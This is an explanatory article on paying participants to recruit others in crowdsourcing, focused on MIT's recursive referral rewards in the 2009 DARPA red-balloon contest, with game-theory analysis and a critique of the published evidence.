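# Paying people to recruit others in crowdsourcing: the DARPA Network Challenge and the design of referral rewards

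## Why pay people for inviting others?

Referral rewards in crowdsourcing are payments to participants for bringing in other participants, on top of any payment for the task itself. *Social Sourcing* (Shi and Hao, 2021) defines crowdsourcing as giving a task to a large, undefined group of people through an open call. The crowd may work for money, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, or for reputation, as on Wikipedia. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) describes both kinds of crowdsourcing and assumes that participants are mostly self-interested. The organiser is whoever sets the task and pays the rewards, and the finder is the participant who completes the task or supplies the answer. In the best-known case of referral rewards, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used them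 to win the 2009 DARPA Network Challenge, a race run by a US defence research agency to locate ten red balloons across the country.

An open call works only if the right people hear it. Zhao (2021) points out in *Mechanism Design Powered by Social Interactions* that an organiser can usually reach only a small number of people directly and must spend money on promotion to find the rest, with no guarantee that the promotion brings in anyone useful. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), members of the MIT team, make the same point in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* about emergencies, such as searches for disaster survivors or a fugitive. The organiser then depends on people to pass the message on, because reaching everybody through mass media costs too much or the disaster has knocked out the infrastructure. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, amateur radio volunteers had to relay emergency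 calls in some areas.

### Chains of acquaintances reach far, and break

*An Experimental Study of the Small World Problem* (Travers and Milgram, 1969) is a famous test of whether acquaintances can carry a message to a distant stranger. Travers and Milgram gave a folder to each of 296 volunteers in Nebraska and Boston and asked them to move it towards a Boston stockbroker. Each holder could post it only to somebody they knew on first-name terms. The volunteers sent on 217 folders, and 64 of these (29%) reached the stockbroker, after passing through 5.2 intermediaries on average. Nobody received money or any other reward. Travers and Milgram thought that chains probably broke because the holder either lacked the motivation to send the folder on or did not know whom to send it to. An organiser who pays people can address only the lack of motivation.

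A much bigger experiment by email helps separate the two. In *An experimental study of search in global social networks*, Dodds, Muhamad and Watts (2003) had more than 60,000 people try to reach one of 18 targets in 13 countries by forwarding messages to acquaintances. Of 24,163 chains, 384 reached their target, a count repeated in Dodds's (2021) lecture slides, *Small-world networks*. Attrition, the share of people at each step who did not forward the message, was between 60 and 68% in 17 of the 18 searches. When the researchers asked people why they had not forwarded it, fewer than 0.3% said they could not think of a suitable recipient. The attrition rate also stayed almost constant along the chains, which does not fit well with the idea that messages got lost as they travelled. The other target, a professor at an American university, had attrition of 54% and received 44% of all completed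 chains. Most senders had been to college and more than half were American, so they may have thought he was easy to reach.

Small differences in willingness have a large effect because the losses compound. About 37% of recipients took part at each step after the first. At that rate, roughly one chain in 390 survives six steps, compared with about one in five or six at the 75% rate of Milgram's participants. Dodds and colleagues put the gain at a factor of about 64. They concluded that even a slight increase in incentives could make such searches succeed, but they inferred this from the arithmetic and from people's stated reasons and did not test a payment. Some of the attrition was also unrelated to motive, since spam filters blocked some messages. Chains are also long for part of the population. *Social Search in “Small-World” Experiments* (2009), an analysis of 162,328 chains, estimated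 that about half could finish in six or seven steps but that the mean was much higher.

The email experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a personal invitation helps. The researchers first tried to recruit senders from a purchased list of email addresses, and under 0.5% responded. Further down the chains, where people were invited by somebody they knew, 37% took part. The gap is very wide, though the comparison is loose because these were different people facing slightly different requests.

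### A plain prize turns friends into rivals

If recruitment chains fail because people lack a motive, a prize for the finder alone may not help, because each person recruited lowers the recruiter's own chance of winning. Suppose a family offers $1,000 to whoever finds its lost dog. Ten people know of the offer, each is equally likely to find the dog, and one of them will. Ana, one of the ten, has an expected reward of $100, which is the sum of each possible payment multiplied by its probability. If she tells her friend Ben, eleven people are searching and her expected reward drops to about $91. If she instead tells ten friends, it drops to $50.

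A bigger prize does not give Ana a reason to tell Ben. With $2,000 on offer, she expects $200 if she keeps quiet and $182 if she tells him, so telling him costs her $18 rather than $9. In Zhao's more extreme example, one participant can earn a sum *x* alone and knows somebody with the same ability. If the first participant invites the second and they split the sum evenly, the first gets only *x*/2.

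All of this assumes that Ben searches the same places as Ana. If he walks in a part of town that she never visits, her own chance of winning doesn't change, so the plain prize gives her no reason to hide the news from him or to share it.

In *Who Gets the Job?*, Chiplunkar, Kelley and Lane (2024) tested whether people behave like Ana, using a field experiment with 496 students in Mumbai who were about to finish college. Each week for six weeks, they told a few randomly chosen students about a 45-minute paid job. In some classes, the students who heard first had to compete for the job; in others, they had a guaranteed place and their classmates could still apply. Students were 5 percentage points, or 30%, more likely to hear of the job when those who heard first did not have to compete for it. Competition especially discouraged sharing with more able classmates, whom an employer would want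 to reach. Doubling the wage improved the quality of applicants, but the people hired at the higher wage were more able still when the students who heard first did not have to compete.

Close friends of an informed student were also about ten percentage points more likely to hear of the job, whether or not there was competition. So people do not follow Ana's calculation exactly, but competition does make them less likely to share information, as her calculation predicts. The jobs were small and created for the experiment, which did not compare different referral payments. The results therefore support the claim that competition discourages sharing more strongly than the claim that paying for referrals solves the problem.

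### Paying the recruiter

Now suppose the family also offers $500 to whoever invited the finder. If Ana tells Ben, she has a one in eleven chance of getting $1,000 and a one in eleven chance of getting $500, so her expected reward is about $136. If she keeps quiet, it is still $100. She should therefore tell Ben, and her other friends as well, because with ten of them searching her expected reward is $300.

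Suppose *n* people already know of the task, the finder receives *f*, and the recruiter of the finder receives *b*. A participant who invites *k* friends goes from an expected reward of *f*/*n* to (*f* + *kb*)/(*n* + *k*). This is an increase exactly when *b* is greater than *f*/*n*, the amount the participant could expect without inviting anyone. The first few recruiters therefore need the largest payments. If the finder's reward is $1,000, *b* must exceed $100 when ten people are searching, but only $1 when a thousand are. If Ana alone knows of the dog, the family has to offer her more than $1,000 for recruiting the finder, because by inviting others she gives up a prize she was certain to win.

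So far the family has paid only for direct referrals, which gives Ana a reason to invite people who won't tell anyone else. If Ben tells Cara, Ana has another rival, and if Cara finds the dog, the $500 goes to Ben. Ana's expected reward falls from $136 to $125. If the family also pays Ana $250 when Cara succeeds, her expected reward rises to about $146, and she now wants Ben to spread the word.

This kind of rule is a recursive incentive, meaning that each recruiter in the chain receives a fixed fraction, here one half, of what the person they recruited receives. The family pays more as the chain gets longer, but the total stays below $2,000 because each payment is half the one before it ($1,000, $500, $250, and so on).

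Paying only for direct referrals is common where recruits do not compete. In HIV self-testing programmes, participants give test kits to people they know and collect a reward when those people test. Recruiters lose nothing when someone else tests, so the payment only has to overcome their indifference. *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals* (Neoh, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in this kind of recruitment commonly get three coupons each. It cites a 2022 study by Zhou and others in which adding money raised the number of contacts who tested, including people who had never tested before.

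Finding the lost dog is a single-answer task, which ends when one person succeeds. The testing programme is an open-ended task, in which every additional participant adds value. Selling a product and getting out the vote are also open-ended. *Mechanism Design for Time Critical and Cost Critical Task Execution via Crowdsourcing* (Nath, Dayama and colleagues, 2012) calls single-answer tasks "atomic" and open-ended tasks "viral", and notes that their rewards are funded differently. When a firm pays customers to bring in customers, the recruits' own purchases fund the rewards. Nobody earns anything from the search for a dog until somebody finds it, and the family has to put up the whole sum itself.

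### What recruiters will do, and how they may cheat

To pay the finder's chain of recruiters, the organiser needs a record of who invited whom, called the recruitment tree. The organiser is at the root, and everyone else has one recruiter, because a person who receives several invitations may accept only one. The winning chain is the path through the tree from the organiser to the finder. If Cara finds the dog, the winning chain runs from the family to Ana to Ben to Cara, and under the family's rule the other people who searched get nothing.

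Ana's decision also depends on what other people do, so game theory applies. Pickard and colleagues work through a small case that fits the lost dog well. Only Ana, Dev and Eve know of the offer. Ana and Dev each have one friend they could tell, and Eve has nobody to tell. The finder receives $1,000 and the finder's recruiter $500, and everyone who knows of the offer is equally likely to find the dog. The table gives the expected rewards, Ana's first and Dev's second.

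| | Dev keeps quiet | Dev tells his friend |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps quiet** | $333, $333 | $250, $375 |
| **Ana tells her friend** | $375, $250 | $300, $300 |

Ana does better by telling her friend whether Dev keeps quiet ($375 against $333) or talks ($300 against $250). Telling is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The bottom right cell of the table is one. The custom of driving on the right is another, because no driver gains by switching sides alone. But driving on the right is not a dominant strategy, because a driver would do worse by keeping right in a country where everybody else keeps left. A prediction based on a Nash equilibrium therefore holds only if people expect the others to play their part, which is not necessary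 with dominant strategies. Nath and colleagues prefer rules with dominant strategies because an organiser cannot count on everybody in a crowd being fully rational.

In the table, Ana and Dev each end up with $300, but they could have had $333 each by agreeing to say nothing. Pickard and colleagues identify this as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individually sensible choices leave both players worse off. The family benefits, though, because five people are now looking for the dog.

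If people are paid to recruit others, some will invent recruits. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as several participants to collect more reward. For example, a shopper might open a second account to claim a refer-a-friend discount for referring herself. The term comes from computer security, where Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) used it for one participant presenting many identities in a computer network. Douceur credits Brian Zill with suggesting the name and cites *Sybil*, Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. The paper showed that without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant, such attacks are always possible except under quite unrealistic assumptions.

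People can also cheat in the other direction by merging, where several people in a chain pose as one participant to raise their joint reward. Merging pays whenever a rule gives one person in a shorter chain more than it would give the same people in total if they took part separately in a longer one. Nath and colleagues call this "node collapse" and point out that the organiser both pays more than the true chain would have cost and loses the record of who recruited whom.

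## What happened in the DARPA Network Challenge?

On Saturday 5 December 2009, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the mainland United States. It offered $40,000 to the first person or team to report where all ten were. Each team organised its own search. The balloons were eight feet across and easy to see from a nearby road, but they were in ten towns and cities, from San Francisco to Miami. According to DARPA (2010), a senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency called the problem "impossible" to solve by conventional intelligence methods. Passers-by could solve it easily if somebody was in touch with the right ones in all ten places.

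The balloons went up at 10 a.m. Eastern time. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang et al., 2011) reports that DARPA was prepared to put them up again the next day and to accept answers for a week. It didn't need to, because the MIT team reported all ten after 8 hours and 52 minutes. (A page on DARPA's website gives "less than seven hours", perhaps because the team finished at 6:52 p.m.) A team from Georgia Tech found nine balloons and two other teams found eight. DARPA's final standings list 58 teams that found at least two.

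### What MIT offered

Five researchers at the MIT Media Lab won the contest. They heard of it by email on the Tuesday before the launch and opened their website on the Thursday evening, according to MIT News' *A social network that ballooned*. They had no large group of followers to call on, and the only money they offered was a prize they had not yet won.

They set aside $4,000 of the prize for each balloon. If the team won, the finder of a balloon would get $2,000, the person who invited the finder would get $1,000, the person who invited that person would get $500, and so on. This is the same recursive incentive as the family's rule for the lost dog, with the sums doubled.

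In an example from Tang and colleagues, Alice joins the team and receives a personal web link. She emails it to Bob, who uses it to join, receives his own link and posts that on Facebook. Carol joins through Bob's link and puts hers on Twitter, where Dave sees it. Dave joins and then spots a balloon. If MIT wins, Dave gets $2,000, Carol $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250. The remaining $250 goes to charity. The team used the links to track who had recruited whom, so it knew whom to pay.

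In a winning chain of *r* people, the payments add up to $4,000 × (1 − 1/2ʳ). As with the lost dog, the total is capped, here at $4,000 for each balloon. The charity's share always equals the payment to the first person in the chain. If Dave had come straight to the website, he would have received $2,000 and the charity the other $2,000. In a chain of 14 people, the first would have received about 24 cents.

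Because the team pays recruiters, Dave gets $2,000 for his balloon, when a plain prize could have paid him $4,000. Tang and colleagues think the payments helped the team because recruits were no longer simply extra competition, and because people outside the United States had a reason to take part. Somebody in London had no chance of seeing a balloon but could earn $1,000 by inviting a cousin in Memphis. About one in three of the tweets that spread the word about the team came from abroad. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the payments without the same figure for a team that did not pay recruiters.

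### How the team grew

Accounts differ on how many people joined the MIT team. Pickard and colleagues count almost 4,400 in the 36 hours or so before the launch, Tang and colleagues more than 5,000, and DARPA almost 5,400. The lowest figure fits best with the rest of the team's data, which imply a total of about 4,200.

Of these people, 845 joined without using another participant's link, and each started a separate tree. The other 3,500 or so, about four in five, joined through somebody's link. The largest tree contained 602 people, about a seventh of the team, and the deepest had 14 levels. Pickard and colleagues found that tree sizes roughly followed a power law, in which most values are small but a few are very large. The number of people each participant recruited had the same kind of distribution, so a few participants did a large share of the recruiting. Some recruits may have been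 strangers, since people could post their links in public, as Bob and Carol do in the example.

The branching factor, the average number of people each participant recruited, was 0.80, or 0.93 when Pickard and colleagues left out single-person trees. These figures imply that about 580 of the 845 people who started trees by joining on their own, or two thirds, recruited nobody. The remaining trees averaged about 14 people each.

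Those 580 people affect one of the team's main claims. Pickard and colleagues report that 56% of participants recruited nobody, and they call this attrition rate significantly lower than the 60 to 68% that Dodds and colleagues found in most of their email searches. But the 56% leaves out everyone who joined alone and recruited nobody. These people had seen the offer and signed up, so attrition should count them. Including them raises MIT's attrition rate to about 62%, within the range of the email experiment, where nobody was paid.

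Even the corrected figures do not measure quite the same thing. The email experiment counted everybody who received a message, including those who ignored it, whereas MIT counted only people who had already signed up, which makes MIT's attrition look low. But MIT's data also count a participant who invited ten friends in vain as a dropout, while the email experiment did not count anyone who forwarded the message as one, even if the recipient ignored it. This makes MIT's attrition look high. It isn't clear which difference is larger, so the comparison does not show that the payments reduced attrition.

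### A comparison with a newsletter

Pickard and colleagues also compare their results with a marketing campaign for an online newsletter. Iribarren and Moro (2009), in *Impact of Human Activity Patterns on the Dynamics of Information Diffusion*, tracked this campaign in 11 European countries. People who recommended the newsletter by email got a chance to win a laptop. Iribarren and Moro (2011), in *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading*, explain that the organisers drew the winner from recommendations whose recipients had clicked on the link, and that sender and recipient would both get the prize. The campaign therefore also rewarded people for recruiting others, but only for those they recruited directly.

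The campaign reached 31,183 people in 7,188 separate trees. The largest had 146 people, and none went beyond eight steps. About 9% of the people who received a recommendation passed it on, to three others on average.

Pickard and colleagues say that their branching factor compares very favourably with 0.26 for the newsletter. But the 0.26 is the 9% multiplied by the three, so it covers only people who had received a recommendation and leaves out those who started the trees, all of whom had recommended the newsletter to somebody. MIT's 0.93 includes the people who started trees, except those who recruited nobody. Calculated in the same way, the newsletter's branching factor is 0.77.

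MIT still did better, with trees averaging about 14 members compared with 4.3 for the newsletter, not counting trees of one person. The real gap was probably wider, because the newsletter's trees include everyone who was sent an email, while MIT's include only people who joined.

The cause of the gap is less clear. MIT offered thousands of dollars and a part in a national treasure hunt, while the newsletter campaign offered a raffle ticket and the newsletter itself. The audience also matters, since the average tree ranged from 3.6 people in France to 6.2 in Spain even though Iribarren and Moro ran the same campaign with the same prize in every country.

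MIT's recruitment was also much faster than the newsletter's. MIT's trees grew within three days, with bursts of sign-ups during the day on Friday and Saturday. The newsletter's trees grew over about three months, and one recipient took 69 days to pass on the message. The payments may have hurried people along, but the date of the contest would have too, since there was no use in joining the search after the contest ended.

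Pickard and colleagues also used internet addresses to estimate where people were, and found that recruiters and recruits lived further apart than a model of friendships on LiveJournal, a blogging site, would predict. They suggest that people made a special effort to invite distant friends to cover more of the country. This would make sense, since a distant friend, like Ben in another part of town, does not compete with the recruiter. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it could have other causes. A link on Twitter can reach strangers anywhere, and the people who joined MIT's team may have had more distant friends than LiveJournal users did.

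### Was recruitment close to a tipping point?

The branching factor, the average number of people each person recruits, has a tipping point at 1. Below 1, each round of recruits tends to be smaller than the last and recruitment dies out, while above 1 the rounds grow and the message can reach a large part of the population. In the 2011 *Science* version of their paper, Pickard and colleagues wrote that their branching factor appeared to be closer to the tipping point than those of earlier campaigns, and that recruitment stopped because the task was complete.

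Their figures can't show how close it was, because the average is below 1 in *any* finite set of trees. Everybody has exactly one recruiter, except the people who started the trees. The number of recruits is therefore the number of people minus the number of trees, and the average number of recruits per person is

(people − trees) / people.

With 4,400 people in 845 trees, the average number of recruits per person is 0.81, almost exactly the 0.80 the team reported. This means only that there were about five people per tree. The average would still have been below 1 if the 845 people who started the trees had brought in every adult in the United States.

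Suppose Ana recruits two people, each of them recruits two more, each of those recruits two more, and then the contest ends. The tree has 15 people, 14 of whom were recruited, so the average is 0.93 recruits per person. Yet everybody who had time to recruit brought in two people, which is well above the tipping point. Another tree that reaches 15 people but stops because nobody else is interested would have the same average.

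To tell these cases apart, we would need to look only at people who joined early enough to have had time to recruit, or compare the size of each round with the previous one. If all of MIT's trees stopped growing on their own, 0.80 is a reasonable estimate of how many people a typical participant recruited, and the campaign was below the tipping point. If the end of the contest cut them short, as Pickard and colleagues believe, the true number was higher and could have been above 1.

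The newsletter campaign averaged 0.77 by the same formula, yet it was far from a tipping point, and all of its trees died out. An average of 0.80 is therefore not evidence of being close to one.

### What the other teams did

The other leading teams found people in quite different ways. The table lists some of them, along with two that did badly.

| Team | Main way of reaching people | Balloons |
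|---|---|---|
| MIT | Payments to the finder and the whole winning chain | 10 |
| Georgia Tech | Charity pledge, press coverage and a high search ranking | 9 |
| Red Balloon Race | Facebook invitations, with payments for sightings and referrals | 8 |
| George Hotz | His own Twitter followers, and trades with other teams | 8 |
| Groundspeak | Emails to its members, who hunt for hidden objects by GPS | 7 |
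| DeciNena | Links in the comments on blogs about the contest | 7 |
| iSchools | Searches of public websites, and university mailing lists | 6 |
| Spot Big Red | Videos, with payments for sightings and confirmations | 1 |
| Harvard Business School | Emails to alumni, and press coverage | 0 |

Georgia Tech's team opened its website three weeks before the launch and promised any winnings to the American Red Cross. Ethan Trewhitt, a team member, explained on the blog of Communications of the ACM that the team thought it unfair for loyal members to get nothing because they happened not to see a balloon, and that it wanted to avoid the paperwork of dividing a prize. The team recruited about 1,400 people, fewer than a third as many as MIT, but it had also worked to appear near the top of Google's results so that people who came across a balloon without knowing about the contest could find the team.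 Georgia Tech's *Team Wins Key Insights* (2009) reports that many people who had spotted a balloon chose this team because of the pledge, and that the whole effort cost $200.

George Hotz, famous for hacking the iPhone, heard about the contest the day before and announced that he was taking part an hour before it began. He had more than 35,000 Twitter followers according to Pickard and colleagues, or almost 50,000 according to DARPA. His followers found four balloons, and he got four more by trading locations with other teams. Groundspeak, the geocaching company, had hundreds of thousands of members and emailed them two days before the launch and again the day before. Hotz and Groundspeak already had large audiences, so they could skip most of the recruiting that MIT had to pay for.

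The iSchools team, a group of five universities, located six balloons, but its own observers found only one of them. The team had tried to recruit students, staff and alumni as observers, but only a handful took part on the day. It worked out the other five locations from Twitter, rival teams' websites and other public sources.

According to DARPA, anyone could have found five correct locations on Twitter alone by the end of the day. A team could therefore reach five with no network of its own, and might get further by trading, so the number of balloons it found is an imperfect measure of how well it recruited. The difficult part was finding all the others, and MIT found only one more than Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech had no record of anyone reporting the balloon in Katy, Texas. If one passer-by there had contacted Georgia Tech early enough, the contest might have ended differently.

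### How much did the payments matter?

Just after the event, HeraldNet's *Balloon-finding contest explores online cooperation* reported that Riley Crane, who led the MIT team, thought sharing the prize was instrumental in winning. Erica Briscoe, one of the leaders of the Georgia Tech team, told MIT News that MIT's payments seemed to have given people more motivation to form a network (*Searching for balloons in a social network*).

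Pickard and colleagues tried to test this with data from Twitter. They obtained about 100 million tweets from the month around the contest, an estimated 20 to 30% of all public tweets from that month, and counted those that mentioned each of five teams. Georgia Tech attracted few. Hotz and the geocachers each attracted a sudden burst that soon faded. MIT started with a handful of people and no large following, but within a couple of days it was attracting about as many tweets as Hotz, and this continued until the contest ended. When the press reported MIT's victory, the number of tweets about the team fell. Pickard and colleagues take this as a sign that the payments, rather than the press or the MIT name, had produced most of the attention.

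This is weak evidence for that conclusion. Once MIT had won, nobody could earn anything by recruiting and there was nothing left to search for, so tweets would probably have fallen whatever had caused them. MIT's rule also gave people a direct reason to post their links, so the tweet count partly measures posting that the team was offering to pay for. And the number of tweets was a poor guide to how many balloons a team found, since Georgia Tech found nine with very few tweets.

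DARPA, however, attributed MIT's and Georgia Tech's success to "far greater media exposure". Its staff interviewed 53 people who had competed and concluded that neither team had a clear advantage over the field in strategy or execution. CNN's Headline News interviewed the MIT team on the day of the launch, and National Public Radio had covered Georgia Tech earlier in the week. Both teams also had well-known names. DARPA's conclusion is a judgement based on interviews, not a measurement, but DARPA was the only party that looked at all the teams and had no team of its own.

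The payments may have built MIT's network, while the press coverage brought in some of the sightings. Most of MIT's recruits joined before the CNN interview on the Saturday, four in five of them through another participant's link. The interview can't explain that growth, and the payments are a likely reason for it. But people who saw a balloon had to decide which team to tell, and DARPA thought the coverage helped make MIT one of the preferred teams.

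The lengths of the ten winning chains would help to show how much the referral payments mattered. The payments played no part in recruiting a finder who came straight to the website, but someone at the end of a long chain might never have heard of the team without them. Pickard and colleagues illustrate one winning chain that ran through a large tree, but one case is little evidence about the other nine.

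Red Balloon Race is the nearest thing to a comparison group. Two recent MIT graduates started it the same week the winning team started, and they also offered money for referrals. They had the MIT connection but not the widespread press coverage, and they found eight balloons. This suggests that a team could do well with payments and little publicity, but it is also consistent with publicity having helped the winning team find its last two balloons.

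Comparing MIT with the other teams doesn't separate the effects of money and press coverage either. Among teams with press coverage, MIT found ten balloons, Georgia Tech nine and Harvard Business School none. Among teams that offered money but had little or no coverage, Red Balloon Race found eight and Spot Big Red one. Other factors clearly mattered a great deal. The Harvard team's leader, for example, admitted spending too much effort on marketing and too little on what to do once the balloons were up.

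The teams' starting dates also complicate the comparison. MIT built a larger network in less than two days than Georgia Tech did in weeks, but it recruited when more people were paying attention. DARPA's website had about 1,000 visitors a day until the *New York Times* covered the contest at the start of December, and then up to 20,000 a day. MIT opened its website during this surge. Team members also advertised the offer on busy websites, and hundreds of thousands of people visited the team's own site.

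Because there was only one contest and teams were not randomly assigned to strategies, there is no way to control for these differences. The payments probably helped MIT recruit quickly, since it started with almost no one and gathered several thousand people in under two days, mostly through participants' links. The evidence that the payments caused MIT to win is much weaker.

Inviting people to the balloon hunt was also unusually easy, because joining was free and fun and took little effort. DARPA thought the fun may have mattered as much as the money. The MIT team suspected that its method would work only for a cause that people saw as good, because anyone who passes on an invitation is also vouching for the cause to their friends.

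## When does it pay to recruit under the MIT rule?

A single formula describes the MIT rule. Suppose a task is worth *v* and the winning chain has *r* people, counting down from the organiser, so that person 1 joined directly and person *r* is the finder. In the version that Pickard and colleagues analyse, the person at position *k* receives

*v* / 2ʳ⁻ᵏ⁺¹

The finder (*k* = *r*) therefore gets *v*/2, the finder's recruiter gets *v*/4, and the first person in the chain gets *v*/2ʳ. For the lost dog, the finder gets $1,000, so *v* is $2,000.

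The payments can never exceed *v*. Call their total *S*:

*S* = *v*/2 + *v*/4 + … + *v*/2ʳ

Doubling every term gives

2*S* = *v* + *v*/2 + … + *v*/2ʳ⁻¹

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except *v* and the last term, so *S* = *v* − *v*/2ʳ. This is less than *v* however long the chain is. An organiser with several tasks can divide the budget equally between them, and the same limit then holds for each. The proof covers only the rewards, so an organiser who also pays to advertise to the first participants has to subtract that money from the budget before setting *v*.

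### Signing up without the recruiter

If Ana sends Ben a link, Ben could ignore it and sign up directly on the organiser's website. He would gain nothing, because his payment depends only on how many people stand between him and the finder. If Ben finds the dog he gets $1,000, and if his recruit Cara finds it he gets $500, whether or not Ana is above him. Under a rule that split the $2,000 equally along the chain, Ben would want to avoid Ana's link, since he and Cara would then get $1,000 each instead of $667 if Cara found the dog.

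But Ben also loses nothing by signing up directly, whereas Ana loses her payment if he does. She therefore depends on his goodwill, or on the link being the easiest way to join. In the balloon hunt, *The limits of social mobilization* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) reports that people outside any recruitment tree found five of the ten balloons, so MIT had no recruiter to pay for half of them. Some of these finders may have heard of the team from the press, and others from a friend whose link they didn't use, but the sign-up records don't show which.

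### Does a recruit add to the search or only share it?

Whether Ana should tell Ben depends on what his joining does to her own chance of success. Pickard and colleagues analyse two extreme cases.

In one, recruits search new ground. Each person has the same small chance ε of finding the answer, no matter how many others are looking. If Ana recruits *x*₁ people, who recruit *x*₂ people between them, and so on, her expected reward is

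ε*v*/2 + ε(*x*₁*v*/4 + *x*₂*v*/8 + …)

Each recruit adds to this sum and nothing reduces it, so Ana should tell everyone she knows. If each person has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the dog, Ana expects $10 on her own. Three friends add $5 each, and if each of them tells two more people, those six add $2.50 each, for a total of $40. (The printed formula in the paper gives recruiters twice the correct amount, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

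In the other case, everyone searches the same ground. The people who know of the task are certain to find the answer between them, and each is equally likely to be the finder. A new recruit now contributes nothing except another competitor. If *N* people know of the task, Ana's expected reward, as a fraction of the finder's reward, is

(1 + *x*₁/2 + *x*₂/4 + …) / *N*

Recruiting raises the top of this fraction, because Ana earns something when her recruits succeed, but it also raises the bottom. Pickard and colleagues consider this case realistic once thousands of people are searching.

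A real search is somewhere in between, and where it falls depends partly on where the recruits live. Rutherford and colleagues simulated recruitment across a map of the United States divided into squares one kilometre wide. Extra residents in a small-town square made the search much more likely to reach somebody there, but in a big city they made almost no difference, because the search nearly always reached somebody anyway. A friend in a small town is therefore more likely than a friend in Manhattan to reach an area the search would otherwise miss.

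If recruiting pays when the answer is certain to be found, it pays even more when recruits raise the chance of success, because Ana's fraction is then multiplied by a chance that grows as people join. MIT's recruits had this extra reason to recruit because the team could pay nobody unless it won. Even someone who had already spotted a balloon needed other people to find the remaining nine.

### Why recruiters can all end up worse off

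The earlier game with Ana, Dev and Eve assumes that everyone searches the same ground. Ana and Dev each do better by telling a friend, but when both do, they get $300 each instead of the $333 they would get if neither did.

In this prisoner's dilemma, recruiting hurts the other players more than it helps the recruiter. If only Ana tells her friend, she gains about $42 and Dev loses about $83. Dev can win back part of his loss by telling his own friend, but Ana then loses more than she gained. Eve, who has nobody to tell, does worst, dropping from $333 to $200.

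The family pays $1,000 if nobody recruits and $1,200 on average if Ana and Dev both recruit, which adds two searchers. In the model, the family gets nothing for the extra $200, because the original three would have found the dog anyway. The real benefit of more searchers is speed, which the model leaves out even though it was the point of the balloon contest.

*Maximal Information Propagation via Lotteries* (Chen and Li, 2021) studies a lottery that poses the same dilemma. A seller tells a few people about a prize draw, and each can pass the news on in return for part of any prize their friends win.

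### How many other people must be searching?

Ana's descendants are all the people below her in the recruitment tree. Let *D* be their number (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + …), and let *W* be the sum *x*₁/2 + *x*₂/4 + …, which weights each descendant by the fraction of the finder's reward that Ana would get if that person succeeded. Let *M* be the number of people, including Ana, who know of the task and are not her descendants.

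If Ana keeps quiet, she expects 1/*M* of the finder's reward. If she recruits, she expects (1 + *W*)/(*M* + *D*). Recruiting is better exactly when

*M* > *D*/*W*

For recruiting to pay, the average fraction that Ana receives for a descendant's success, *W*/*D*, must be greater than her chance of winning if she says nothing. The table shows how much the shape of her tree matters when she has 12 descendants.

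| How the 12 people join | *W* | *D*/*W* | Smallest *M* at which recruiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana invites all of them | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Ana invites three, who invite three each | 3.75 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Each person invites one other, in a single chain | just under 1 | just over 12 | 13 |

Long, thin chains are worst for Ana because most of the people in them compete with her but would earn her almost nothing. In the best case, where she invites everybody herself, *M* still has to be at least 3. So if everyone searches the same ground, an organiser who tells only one or two people can't rely on them to spread the word.

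This is why the small game includes Eve. Without Eve, Ana expects $500 whether or not she tells her friend, as long as Dev keeps quiet. If Dev tells his friend, Ana expects $375 if she tells hers and $333 if she doesn't. So Ana gains by telling her friend only if she thinks Dev will tell his.

For larger groups, Pickard and colleagues prove that universal recruiting is a Nash equilibrium as long as no tree contains more than half of the people. This is weaker than proving that recruiting is a dominant strategy, because it assumes that everybody else recruits.

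Their proof takes the worst shape, a single chain, for which *W* is 1 − 1/2ᴰ. The last step treats this as 1 and concludes that recruiting pays whenever *M* is greater than *D*. *M* actually has to be greater than *D*/(1 − 1/2ᴰ), which is slightly more than *D* but never more than *D* + 1. The result still holds because Ana belongs to her own tree. If the tree contains at most half of the *N* people, she has at most *N*/2 − 1 descendants, which leaves at least *N*/2 + 1 people outside the tree. *M* is therefore at least *D* + 2, which is above the required minimum.

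MIT's largest tree contained about a seventh of the team. The theorem concerns the trees that would form if everybody recruited, so the actual trees aren't enough to confirm that its condition held. Still, probably no participant controlled access to half of the people the team could have reached. The condition is also stricter than necessary for most trees. For example, if Ana and two others know of the task, she gains by inviting a million people directly, even though her tree then contains nearly everyone.

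### Inviting some friends and not others

The theorem assumes that people tell either all of their friends or none. Pickard and colleagues also wrongly claim that someone who can choose which friends to invite will still invite them all, provided that at least three quarters of the people are not that person's descendants.

Suppose 1,000 people will know of the lost dog if everybody recruits. Ana has 125 friends to invite. 124 of them will tell nobody, and the last will start a chain of 125 people, including himself. If she invites them all, Ana will have 249 descendants, just under a quarter of the total, and her expected reward is $64. If she leaves out the friend who starts the chain, it is $72. The chain brings in 125 competitors, but Ana can expect only about as much from the whole chain as from two friends who tell nobody.

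In general, inviting another friend pays only if the average fraction Ana would receive from that friend's branch is greater than the fraction she already expects. The most successful recruiters therefore have the most to lose from a bad branch. This is probably a minor problem in practice, because Ana can rarely know in advance that a friend will start a long, thin chain.

Other payment rules avoid the problem by keeping recruits from competing with their recruiter. In *Maximal Information Propagation with Budgets*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) consider a sponsor with a fixed budget who only wants to spread a message. Splitting the money equally among everyone who hears it discourages invitations, just as a plain prize does. Their simplest alternative sets aside a fixed sum for each layer of the network, meaning the people at the same distance from the sponsor. People in a layer divide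 its sum according to how many others each has informed. Their recruits belong to the next layer and draw on a different sum, so informing everybody is a dominant strategy. But this rule pays people only for spreading the message, so it would not by itself give anyone a reason to look for a dog.

### What an invitation costs

The model assumes that inviting someone takes no effort, so any gain is enough to justify recruiting. If ten people are searching for the dog, recruiting a friend who tells nobody else is worth about $36 to Ana. If a thousand are searching, it is worth 50 cents. At MIT's final size of about 4,400 people, such a recruit was worth about $2.30 across all ten balloons, even if the team had been certain to win. A large crowd makes the condition for recruiting easy to meet, but the gain is then so small that the effort of writing an email could outweigh it.

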